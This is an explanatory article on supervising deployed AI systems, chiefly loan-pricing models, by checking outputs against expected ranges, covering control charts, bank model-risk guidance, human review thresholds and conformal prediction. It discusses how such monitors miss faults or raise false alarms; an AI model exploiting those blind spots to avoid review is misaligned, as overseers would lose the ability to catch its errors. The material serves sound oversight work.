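# Checking deployed AI decisions against expected ranges

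## What an outcome-range check is

An outcome-range check is a way to supervise an AI system that is already in use. A separate process, the monitor, compares the system's decisions, or their later outcomes, with an expected range of values and raises an alarm when a result falls outside it. The range can come from a reference model, which is a simpler or independent model that predicts the same quantity, or from a historical baseline, which is a record of past behaviour. Banks run such checks on the models they use to price loans and measure risk, partly because their supervisors ask for similar comparisons in their guidance. Cloud-computing companies sell monitoring services that work on the same principle.

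Suppose a lender uses an AI system to set interest rates on personal loans. An applicant asks for $20,000 over five years, and the AI quotes 11.0%. The lender also runs a reference model that uses only a few facts about each applicant, and it predicts 8.2% for this one. The lender knows roughly how far the two normally differ, which gives an expected range of 6.9% to 9.5%. The quote is 1.5 percentage points above the top of that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. The gap between 8.2% and 11.0% costs the applicant about $27 a month, or about $1,640 over the life of the loan.

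The quoted rate is an output, which is something the AI system decides or produces, and the lender can see it at once. An outcome is something that happens in the world after the decision, such as whether the applicant repays, and the lender may wait years to learn it. Despite its name, an outcome-range check can test either outputs or outcomes, and much of what follows depends on which it tests.

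### The five parts

The loan check has five parts: a measured quantity, a reference, a range, an alarm and a response.

The measured quantity here is the interest rate, so the monitor can detect only faults that affect the rate. If the AI quotes sensible rates but approves loans three times too large, the monitor won't raise an alarm. The reference supplies the expected value, 8.2%. The range is how far from that value the lender will let a quote fall, here 1.3 points either way. The alarm sends the result to a person or program that can act on it, and the response is what then happens to the quote.

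The reference and the range are separate decisions. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) treat them separately in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, because the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. For example, if the lender's rates across all customers usually run from 5% to 14%, the 11.0% quote is ordinary against that historical baseline and odd only against a prediction for this particular applicant.

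The response is the part a lender can most easily leave vague. Naveed and colleagues require a remedy to change something in the system, so an alert alone does not count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, recommends that each monitored condition come with a required response, a deadline and a named authority who confirms or resolves the event. This advice applies well enough to lending, and for the loan it could mean that no offer goes out until a loan officer has confirmed or changed the rate, which the officer must do within one working day.

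### Control charts, fixed rules and tests

The idea comes from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell telephone system, introduced the control chart in 1924. It plots successive measurements of a product against an upper and a lower limit, which the engineer calculates from the variation of the process. Shewhart's *Quality Control Charts* (1926) starts from the fact that a manufacturer cannot make all units identical, however careful the procedure. Some variation is normal, so the task is to notice when there is more than chance explains. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows a prediction, within limits, of how it will vary. Lenders later applied similar thinking to credit scorecards, the formulas that turn a loan application into points. They compare new applicants' scores with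 those of the people whose records they used to build the formula. Banks' trading desks work under limits on positions and losses, some of which are based on a model's estimate of what a portfolio could lose on an ordinary day.

Control limits differ from the older practice of fixed tolerances. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, dated "go, no-go" limits to about 1870. Under these limits, a part was acceptable if its dimensions lay between two set values, and the inspector didn't need to know how the process usually behaved. A legal cap on interest rates is a rule of this older type. A check against a 36% cap would pass the 11.0% quote, however unusual it was for the applicant. For a much riskier applicant, the reference model might predict 35.2%, with a range of 33.9% to 36.5%, and a quote of 36.3% would then be normal but illegal. A lender therefore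 needs the cap to catch illegal rates and the range to catch unusual ones.

Testing before deployment differs in another way. The lender runs the AI on old applications whose results it already has, so it can count errors directly. The monitor works on live applications, whose results are not yet known, so it uses an expected range instead. But the test covers only the conditions in the test data. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a commercial monitoring service, gives two lending examples. In one, a financial institution trained a loan-approval model on records that always included the applicant's age, then made age an optional field on the form. In the other, mortgage rates fell after training, which made the same loan more affordable on the same income, so the older model would reject too many people. A test on the original data could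 not have caught either problem, because both arose after the institution ran it.

### Single outputs, batches and outcomes

People use the same words, "monitoring" or "range check", for three procedures that differ in what they can prevent.

A single-output check compares one decision with its range before the decision takes effect. For the 11.0% quote, the lender's software holds the offer while the monitor compares it with the range of 6.9% to 9.5%, and the applicant sees nothing until somebody has dealt with the alarm. The check can stop the offer only because the software holds it. If the lender sends the quote before comparing it, the lender can at best apologize and correct the offer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that detecting an anomaly is ineffective once it is too late to intervene safely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that monitors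 examine the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, before those actions have external effects.

A batch check looks at many outputs together, so it can catch faults too small to show in any one decision. Suppose a software update makes the AI add 0.6 points to every quote. An applicant who would have received 8.2% now receives 8.8%, which is still well inside the range, and most other quotes also stay inside theirs. But random differences largely cancel in an average. If 400 quotes were independent, a range of 1.3 points either way for one loan would shrink to 1.3/√400, or 0.065 points, for their mean. Quotes from the same hour are never quite independent, so the lender might allow 0.2 points instead, and a shift of 0.6 would still fall outside that range.

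Checking decisions in batches delays the discovery of problems. The service that Nigenda and colleagues describe analyses its data in hourly batches and starts each job up to twenty minutes after the hour, to spread the computing load. A bad quote issued at one minute past nine therefore goes unexamined until ten at the earliest. A batch check cannot stop the decisions in a batch unless the lender holds the whole batch back, which some overnight processes allow. But it can prompt the lender to withdraw the update, contact the affected applicants and prevent the same problem in the next hour's quotes.

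Larger batches can make a check more reliable, but they can also hide short-lived faults. Nigenda and colleagues trained a simple classifier on census records and measured a difference of about 0.2 between groups of people in how often they had the favourable label. They then gave the monitor acceptable ranges that did or did not contain this value, and ran it 100 times at each sample size. With about 200 records, it was right more than 80% of the time when the value lay inside the range or far outside it, and slightly less often in an intermediate case. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right. Shewhart showed the drawback of large batches with 204 measurements of electrical resistance in pieces of insulating material. When he grouped them in fours, in the order of manufacture, some averages fell outside the limits, and further research found the causes. The trouble no longer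 showed when the measurements were split into two groups of 102, or when they were thoroughly shuffled before being grouped in fours. Faults in a process tend to come and go, and a large or shuffled batch mixes the bad stretch with the good ones. For example, a pricing fault that lasts ten minutes will hardly move a monthly average.

An outcome check compares the results of decisions with the expected range once those results are known. Suppose the lender expected between 30 and 50 of every 1,000 borrowers to fall behind in the first year, and 80 did. That result raises an alarm, but by then the lender has paid out all 1,000 loans. It can still change future prices, set money aside for losses or offer some borrowers new terms. Although it comes late, this check provides evidence that the others lack about whether the rates matched the risk. Naveed and colleagues note that a shift in a model's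 outputs, which a monitor can observe straight away, does not by itself show that its predictions have got worse.

### False alarms and missed faults

An alarm indicates that a value is unusual, which is different from being wrong. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm on a sound decision (a false alarm) or fail to raise one on a faulty decision (a missed fault).

The 11.0% quote could be a false alarm. Perhaps the AI had access to the applicant's recent payment history, which showed three missed card payments, while the reference model used only income, loan size and an older credit score. In that case 11.0% is a fair price for the risk, and the alarm went off only because the two models had different information. The quote could also be a real error, for example if the AI counted one debt twice. The monitor sends the same message in both cases, so somebody has to open the file to find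 out which it is.

Another applicant has the same expected range, 6.9% to 9.5%. The AI leaves out the applicant's car loan and quotes 7.1%, but the lender's policy would give 9.3% with the loan included. Both rates are inside the range, so the check raises no alarm. Because of this missed fault, the lender undercharges by 2.2 percentage points for five years.

Narrowing the range catches more faults but raises more false alarms. For example, a lender might issue 1,000 quotes a day, 20 of them faulty. With a narrow range, the monitor catches 12 of the 20 and raises false alarms on 49 (5%) of the 980 sound quotes. With a wide range, it catches only 5 and raises about 10 false alarms. The narrow range therefore requires 46 more reviews a day and catches 7 more faults. If a review costs $20, the narrow range is worth having once an average fault costs more than about $131 (46 × $20 ÷ 7). These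 numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies generally, and it shows that no statistical formula can set the width of a range without the costs. With the usual control limits, an engineer would look for nonexistent trouble about three times in 1,000 samples, provided the process was stable and its variation followed the normal bell curve. Shewhart thought the right figure depended largely on how expensive the needless search was.

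Counting the errors is harder than defining them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a guideline that operators set and document their tolerance for each kind of error and record how many occur. False alarms can be counted, since every alarm leaves a file to review. But if the loan officer corrects 11.0% to 8.4% and nothing bad happens afterwards, that doesn't show that the alarm was false, because the correction may have prevented the harm. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey on robots, makes this point about interventions in general and says that identifying false alarms takes independent evidence of failure. Missed faults leave no file, so to estimate them the lender has to draw a sample of quotes that raised no alarm and have someone price them again from scratch.

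Few published evaluations come from live systems. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in production. A lender that buys such a tool should probably treat the tool's error rates on its own loans as unknown until it has measured them.

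For the same reason, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Shewhart pointed out that the first eight of the 204 resistance measurements gave no sign of trouble, although the process was not under control. He advised against concluding that a process was stable before at least 25 successive groups of four had stayed within the limits. Even a long run without alarms is evidence only that the charted quantity is stable. If the AI had left out car loans since its first day in use, its quotes would be steady and mostly within their ranges, but too low.

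## What bank guidance asks for: SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

US bank supervisors asked banks to check their models against expected ranges well before most lenders used AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a wrong or misused model. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

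The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be judgements, but the output must be a number. An AI system that quotes interest rates fits this definition.

### Three elements of validation

The agencies asked banks to validate each model, which means checking that it performs as expected for its intended use. Validators should generally be independent of the people who built or use the model. Validation has three core elements.

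Evaluating conceptual soundness means examining how the developers designed the model, what data they used and what they assumed. For the pricing AI, a reviewer might ask whether the people in the training data resemble current applicants. The reviewer might also change an applicant's income by $100 and see whether the quoted rate moves by a plausible amount.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. It is meant to show whether changes in products, customers or markets mean the model needs work. It includes process verification, which checks that the data and code are correct, and benchmarking, which compares the model's estimates with those from other sources.

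Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened, so a check on how many borrowers later fall behind on payments resembles it. A range check on the AI's quotes resembles benchmarking.

The Federal Reserve and OCC gave banks a method for setting acceptable error but no numbers. The bank looks at how outcomes scatter around the model's predictions and decides how much error it will accept. If outcomes fall consistently outside that range, the bank should redevelop the model, but a single result outside it does not call for this. The bank's written policies should also include accuracy targets, standards for acceptable discrepancies and procedures for dealing with unacceptable ones.

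### Benchmarking and its two cautions

A benchmark for a credit model might come from a vendor, an industry consortium or a credit bureau. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that a bank that prices securities may have a more accurate model that takes too long to run every day but can serve as a benchmark. When the model and benchmark differ, the bank should find out why, and whether the gap is within the range it would expect for that comparison.

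The agencies added two cautions that apply to any outcome-range check that uses a reference model. One is that a difference between the model and the benchmark does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction and may rest on different data or methods. The 11.0% quote could therefore have been sound. A lender that automatically replaced every unusual quote with the benchmark's figure would lose any relevant information that the AI used and the benchmark did not.

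The other caution is that close agreement can give a bank false comfort. Suppose the AI predicts that 4.0% of a group of borrowers will default, and a vendor's model predicts 4.2%. The gap is too small to trigger an alert. But the developers of both models used loans from years of low unemployment. A recession follows, and 7% default. The models agreed because their data had the same gap. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies list common data, assumptions and methods among the things that can affect several models at once. So before a lender treats agreement as evidence, it should check what the two models have in common, because agreement is much stronger evidence when the models were built on separate data.

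### Overrides as evidence about a model

An override occurs when a person ignores, alters or reverses a model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or is not performing as intended. They asked banks to evaluate why overrides happen and to track how the overridden cases turn out. If staff override a model often, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model often needs revision.

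When a loan officer responds to an alarm by changing a quote from 11.0% to 8.4%, the change protects one applicant. A record of the change and the reason for it is also evidence about the AI. If officers change 40 quotes in a month and write in 30 cases that the AI counted a debt twice, the lender has found a fault in the system that no single alarm could have established.

It is harder to find out whether the overrides were right. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants because it predicts that 12% of them will default, and officers approve 200 of them. If 24 of the 200 (12%) default, the officers' judgement added nothing. If only six (3%) default, the officers can evidently pick out applicants who are safer than the model predicts. But when officers reject applicants whom the AI would have approved, the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid, so it can directly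 test only the overrides that ended in a loan.

A low override rate is also ambiguous, because officers may agree with the model or may be too busy to question it. The Federal Reserve and OCC also noted that people are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour. For example, the applicant whom the AI quoted 7.1% after leaving out a car loan is pleased with the rate, and an officer with a monthly sales target has little reason to question it. Officers will probably notice overly high quotes first, because those lose customers. For this reason, the agencies also wanted criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model.

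Some changes apply to whole groups of decisions. For example, a lender that knows its AI underestimates the risk of self-employed applicants might add half a point to all their rates. Bankers call this an overlay. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* booklet for bank examiners asked banks to document such adjustments and to show results with and without them. It also warned against using an overlay as a reason not to improve the model. To monitor whether the model is getting better or worse, the lender needs to store the AI's original rate as well as the final one.

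### Judging the model, not the decision

The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks doing outcomes analysis to establish expected ranges for actual outcomes and to investigate the reasons for any variation. Back-testing, one form of this analysis, compares forecasts with later outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The agencies wrote that its purpose "is to test the model, not individual forecast values." A result outside the range might mean that the model omits something important, that its equations have the wrong form, or that the miss was due to chance. Because long-term loans take years to produce results, the agencies also asked for early-warning measures that start soon after a model's introduction.

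That aim is sensible for a forecast, because a prediction that 4% of borrowers will default can't be right or wrong about any one of them. But it leaves individual decisions unprotected. Suppose the pricing AI issues 60,000 quotes in a quarter, and 40 are 2.8 points too high. The errors raise the average rate by less than 0.002 points, too small a change for any quarterly review to detect. It might even be reasonable to pass the model, given how rarely it fails. But 40 people would still pay too much, and only a check on each quote could have prevented that.

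The timing differs too. The agencies wanted monitoring to continue "periodically", at a frequency suited to the model, the available data and the risk. They did not ask banks to hold each output until a monitor had compared it with a range. A discrepancy led to an investigation of the model, possibly weeks after the decisions that revealed it had taken effect. A bank could therefore comply fully with SR 11-7 without a runtime check, meaning one that acts while the system is making decisions. SR 11-7 did not discourage banks from adding one, and its alarms would be useful in the periodic review.

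### Thresholds in the OCC handbook

In its handbook, which applied until April 2026, the OCC expected banks to turn these principles into working limits. Once the board had decided how much risk it would accept (the bank's risk appetite), the bank was to set limits on how staff used each model and targets for the model's accuracy, and compare performance with them in monitoring reports. If a model significantly breached a threshold, staff were to escalate the matter and take steps to reduce the risk. The handbook's chapters on validation and monitoring give no figures for these thresholds. The FDIC likewise described policies in which a bank chooses how often to monitor, how accurate a model has to be and what to do if performance deteriorates.

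The handbook gives more detail on using a benchmark model, or "challenger", which developers usually build alongside the main model. The bank then tracks both. If the main model underperforms and nobody can explain the differences, the bank can use the challenger instead until it fixes the problem. A lender that has already tested its reference model in this way can fall back on that model when it needs to switch the AI off.

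The clearest account of threshold testing concerns systems that flag possible money laundering. Banks often can't back-test these systems because nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place. The OCC described two substitutes. In above-the-line testing, staff review the activity that the system flagged and count, for example, how many alerts were false or how many led to an official report. In below-the-line testing, they sample the activity that the system did not flag and look for cases it missed. The bank then decides whether the rate of missed cases is within its tolerance.

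Suppose a system screens 100,000 transactions and flags 500, of which 50 prove suspicious, so nine out of ten alerts are false alarms. Staff then examine 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged transactions and find two suspicious ones. This suggests the system missed about 200 cases in total, four times as many as it caught. But with only two cases in the sample, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. The bank would need a much larger sample to know whether it was within a tolerance of, say, one missed case per 1,000 transactions. A lender that estimates its missed faults by sampling quotes that raised no alarm will have the same difficulty, because serious faults are usually rare.

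### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with the OCC and the FDIC. It is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the 2011 guidance. The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, withdrew both the 2011 guidance and the handbook booklet.

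| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed interval; timing depends on the model and its use |
| Persistent results outside the accepted range | The bank should adjust or redevelop the model | Adjustment or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Benchmarking | Part of ongoing monitoring, with two cautions | One way to assess a model's design; no cautions |
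| Overrides | Evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
| Size of bank | No figure; effort in proportion to the use of models | Most relevant above $30 billion in total assets |
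| Force | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The 2026 guidance drops the annual review and lets each bank decide how often to review its models. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2011 guidance let a bank use the review simply to confirm earlier validation work, and the OCC had told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year. Still, under the yearly schedule, someone had to look even at models that had shown no problems.

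The omission of overrides seems to matter more for outcome-range checks. The new text keeps outcomes analysis and the idea that a bank sets its own performance thresholds. But a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, while officers' corrections are available the same day. A bank that stops analysing overrides because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies no longer mention them would lose one of its earliest signs of trouble. The agencies gave no specific reason for the omission.

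The narrower definition of a model affects the tool that sets the expected range as well as the AI being checked. A lender might set the range with a spreadsheet that looks up a typical rate for each credit score. Under SR 26-2, this spreadsheet would probably not count as a model. In 2011 the agencies asked for rigorous benchmark models and accurate, complete benchmark data, but the new text has no equivalent. The lender therefore has to decide for itself whether to check the spreadsheet, even though a mistake in it could produce hundreds of false alarms or hide real faults.

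The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition refers to adverse financial consequences. When an applicant pays $1,640 too much over five years, the bank keeps the extra money unless a complaint, a lawsuit or a regulator forces a refund. The bank can't ignore such errors, because consumer protection law still applies, but a model risk team that works only from the new definition might give them less attention.

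The $30 billion figure is not a strict limit, and a smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they added that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank should not face criticism just for keeping no benchmark, but supervisors could act if it ran up dangerous losses because it had ignored a failing model.

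Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called novel and rapidly evolving. Other AI models remain in scope. SR 26-2 therefore applies to the pricing AI if it is a conventional machine-learning model trained on past loans, but not if the lender replaces it with a language model that reads the application and proposes a rate. The lender could still test the language model's rates against the same range of 6.9% to 9.5%. The agencies left each bank to choose controls for excluded systems through its own risk management. The OCC also announced in its bulletin that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

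The UK and Canada have kept more of the older approach. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), includes benchmarking and override analysis among the tests for a model in use. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The supervisor expects institutions to monitor models after deployment, and the guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

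### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including customer-service chatbots, although the term usually means AI far beyond human ability. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers other kinds of model.

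Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with the system's technical sophistication mattering less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The part of the OCC framework on performance monitoring comes closer to a runtime check than anything in SR 11-7 or SR 26-2. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may base its metrics, thresholds and escalation rules on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring, including real-time observation, may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

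A bank needs separate thresholds for an agent's overall accuracy and for individual payments. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and the bank requires 99.9% of them to be correct, which allows ten errors. If the agent makes only one error that day but sends $2 million to the wrong account, its accuracy is 99.99%, which still meets the requirement. To prevent the loss, the bank needs a check on individual payments, such as requiring a person to confirm any payment above $100,000 to a new recipient.

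The framework has terms for different kinds of human involvement. According to Morrison Foerster, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The payment rule above is human-in-the-loop. A bank making 10,000 payments a day could hardly have someone approve each one, so it would need to reserve approval for the few that could do serious damage. The OCC accordingly lists operating volume among the considerations, along with autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action.

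The OCC does not expect banks to assess their AI or their risk management against its framework, which sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster still considers it a useful indication of what examiners may look at. In mid-2026, before the framework appeared, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already questioning banks in routine examinations about AI governance, the risks of outside vendors and kill switches, which shut a system down, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

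### Is existing practice enough for generative AI?

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and to use the framework to supplement what banks already do about models, technology and compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI systems. Banks may need to adapt them, because a generative system can give different answers to the same question and a vendor may update it continuously.

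A commentary in American Banker, a trade newspaper, supports the April guidance's exclusion of language models but objects that regulators removed one framework without supplying another, even though examiners will keep asking questions. It argues that the agencies wrote SR 11-7 for deterministic statistical models, which always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance. The American Bankers Association was more favourable, welcoming the new text as making room for responsible innovation.

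The November framework partly addresses the objection, since examiners now have a common set of topics. But banks still have no standard for how much monitoring is enough for a language model.

Some of the old techniques carry over more easily than others. Reviewing a model's design is difficult when nobody can trace how it reached its answer, a problem the OCC had already acknowledged for complex AI in its handbook. Benchmarking, override analysis and outcomes analysis don't require that knowledge, because they use only what the system produced and what happened next. A lender could apply all three to a language model that quotes interest rates, but it would have to allow for some extra variation. If the same application, submitted ten times, gets quotes from 8.0% to 9.1%, the lender needs to know that before deciding how wide the expected range should be.

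Checking outcomes against a range is harder when the output is a letter to a customer or a series of tool calls, since there may be no single number to compare. SR 26-2 excludes systems based on their technology, but the form of the output matters more for this kind of check. For a generative system that produces a rate, a price or a probability of default, the monitoring methods in SR 11-7 are probably still a good starting point, even though no US guidance now calls for banks to use them.

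## A simple model as the yardstick

The lender's range of 6.9% to 9.5% is the reference model's prediction plus or minus an allowance of 1.3 percentage points. A statistical method called split conformal prediction calculates this allowance from past decisions. Under one assumption, it keeps the false alarm rate at or below a level the lender has chosen.

### From past loans to a range

The lender first builds its reference model, such as a short formula that uses income, loan size and credit score. It then takes 999 other loans that its officers have reviewed and judged sound. For each loan, it records the absolute difference between the AI's rate and the formula's. If the AI quoted 7.9% and the formula gives 7.5%, the difference is 0.4 points. The lender sorts the 999 differences from smallest to largest and, for a false alarm rate of 1%, takes the 990th, which here is 1.3 points. If the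 formula predicts 8.2% for a new applicant, the expected range is 6.9% to 9.5%.

Suppose a new quote is sound and comes from the same kind of business as the 999 old ones. When all 1,000 distances are ranked, the new one is equally likely to hold any place. Setting the limit at the 990th smallest old distance therefore gives the new quote a 990 in 1,000 chance of passing and a 10 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm.

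In general, let n be the number of past loans, α the false alarm rate the lender will accept, and r the reference model's prediction for the new case. The allowance q is the k-th smallest distance, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and the expected range runs from r − q to r + q. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent rule, with a small correction that allows for the new case. The correction matters most in small samples. With 98 past loans, k would be 99, and there is no 99th distance to take, so a lender that wants a 1% rate needs at least 99 past loans.

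The counting argument relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If somebody shuffled the new loan in among the old ones, its distance would not tend to identify it. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual statistical assumption that cases are independent and come from the same distribution, but it fails if the lender starts offering a different kind of loan or its applicants change over time. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives a guarantee for some such cases, but it is lower than 99% by an amount that depends on the data. Without an estimate of this amount, a lender can't predict its false alarm rate.

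*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, so the reference model doesn't have to be accurate. If the formula predicted 9% for everybody, the distances would be much larger, and the 990th might be 4.5 points, giving a range of 4.5% to 13.5%. The false alarm rate would still be 1%, but the 11.0% quote would pass, along with most other faults. A better reference model gives the lender a narrower range at the same false alarm rate.

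### What the 1% leaves out

Researchers usually apply the method to a quantity that has a true value. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), for example, puts a range around a predicted radiation dose in a treatment plan, and the guarantee is about how often that range contains the true target value. The lender measures the distance between two models, either of which could be wrong, so its guarantee covers only sound quotes, about 1% of which will raise an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many faulty quotes pass, but the lender could estimate this by planting errors in old applications, such as a debt counted twice, and counting how many of the resulting quotes fall inside the range.

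The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 loans that the lender might have happened to pick. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the number of past cases governs how stable the achieved rate is from one set to another. For a target of 1%, the long-run false alarm rate will lie within these limits for 95 of every 100 sets, provided no two distances are exactly equal:

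| Past loans | Distance that sets the range | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | The largest | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | The 990th smallest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | The 9,900th smallest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A lender with only 99 past loans and 1,000 sound quotes a day might therefore get hardly any false alarms, or 37 a day, and would not know in advance which to expect.

The false-alarm rate is also an average across applicants, so it can differ between groups. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 sound quotes go to employees and 100 to self-employed people, whose incomes the formula predicts less well. Of ten false alarms, one might involve an employee and nine might involve self-employed applicants. The overall rate is then 1%, as the method guarantees, but the monitor holds up 9% of the sound quotes to self-employed people and about 0.1% of those to employees.

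Real reference models probably have this problem. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used US credit score with a machine-learning model, using the credit records of a million households. The score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual probability of default. It misclassified 26% of people with the best scores and 70% of "near prime" borrowers, whose scores fall just short of good. If a lender built its formula on such a score and used one allowance for everybody, the range would probably be too narrow for near-prime applicants and wide enough to hide faulty decisions about those with the best scores.

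The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate allowance for each group from that group's past loans. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a more general method that lets the allowance vary with the features of the case. Either way, the lender needs enough past loans of each kind. It won't have enough for every group, because traits combine into many small groups, such as applicants who are young, self-employed and new to the country.

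The officers may also have missed faults in the past loans. Suppose 15 of the 999 were faulty, each with a distance of more than 3 points, and all the sound loans had smaller distances. The 990th smallest distance would then belong to a faulty loan. The range for the new applicant would stretch from below 5.2% to above 11.2%, and the quote of 11.0% would raise no alarm. But if officers are too strict and discard every quote that looks odd, including sound ones, the range will be too narrow and the lender will get more than 1% false alarms.

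A bias that both models share is harder to see. Suppose the lender's staff used to charge people from one neighbourhood half a percentage point more than others with the same risk, and developers trained both the AI and the formula on those loans using postcodes. The formula predicts 8.7% where 8.2% would be fair, and the AI also quotes 8.7%, so the distance between them is zero. Changing the allowance doesn't help, because the bias has moved the centre of the range.

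### The objection from disagreement

A lender pays for a complex model because it makes better decisions than a simple one, and it can only do better where the two models differ. The monitor raises alarms where they differ most, so it seems that alarms will fall on the AI's best decisions as well as its worst, and that a lender that went back to the simple model after every alarm would lose some of the complex model's advantage.

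Good evidence supports the premise that complex credit models do better, although the margin is modest. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) used the same credit bureau data to compare logistic regression, the traditional choice for scorecards, with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Given one borrower who went on to default and one who did not, the logistic model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 86.5% of the time, and XGBoost about 88.3%. At a cautious limit on risk, XGBoost would have approved 67.7% of applicants, compared with 65.2% for logistic regression, and cut the share of eventual defaulters who got approval by at least 9%.

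These are net changes, so they don't show how often the two models disagreed. If approvals rose by 2.5 points, the new model could have reversed the old model's rejections for 2.5% of all applicants and changed no other decisions. Or it could have reversed rejections for 10% and approvals for 7.5%, in which case a monitor would raise about seven times as many alarms.

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) compared the machine-learning model used by Upstart, an online lending platform, with a traditional logistic model that Upstart had developed in coordination with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the published version of the paper, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the applicants with low credit scores whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. Many of these applicants have short credit histories and are unlikely to default.

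The complex model seems to have been right more often in both kinds of disagreement. Di Maggio and colleagues found that the platform's loans to people with low credit scores earned no less than its other loans. They also followed people the platform rejected but the traditional model would have accepted. Those who borrowed from another lender were more likely than the platform's borrowers to default on a credit card within about a year. This comparison is less convincing, because the other lenders may have charged more, and expensive loans can cause defaults. One of the three authors works for Upstart.

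About two thirds of the platform's gain in accuracy came from extra data, such as education and employment, and a third from the more sophisticated model. A lender could therefore remove much of the disagreement by using the same data in its simple formula as the AI uses. If the formula had included the three missed card payments, it might have predicted a rate close to 11.0%.

Still, when a complex model is about as accurate as a simple one, a disagreement between them is poor evidence that the complex model has found something. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines data used to predict whether people accused of crimes will reoffend. The most accurate simple model had a rival that was within one percentage point of its accuracy but gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. Exactly one of two conflicting yes-or-no predictions is right, so for every 17 people they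 disagreed about, the more accurate model was right about at most 9 and the rival about at least 8, which gives almost no reason to believe one over the other.

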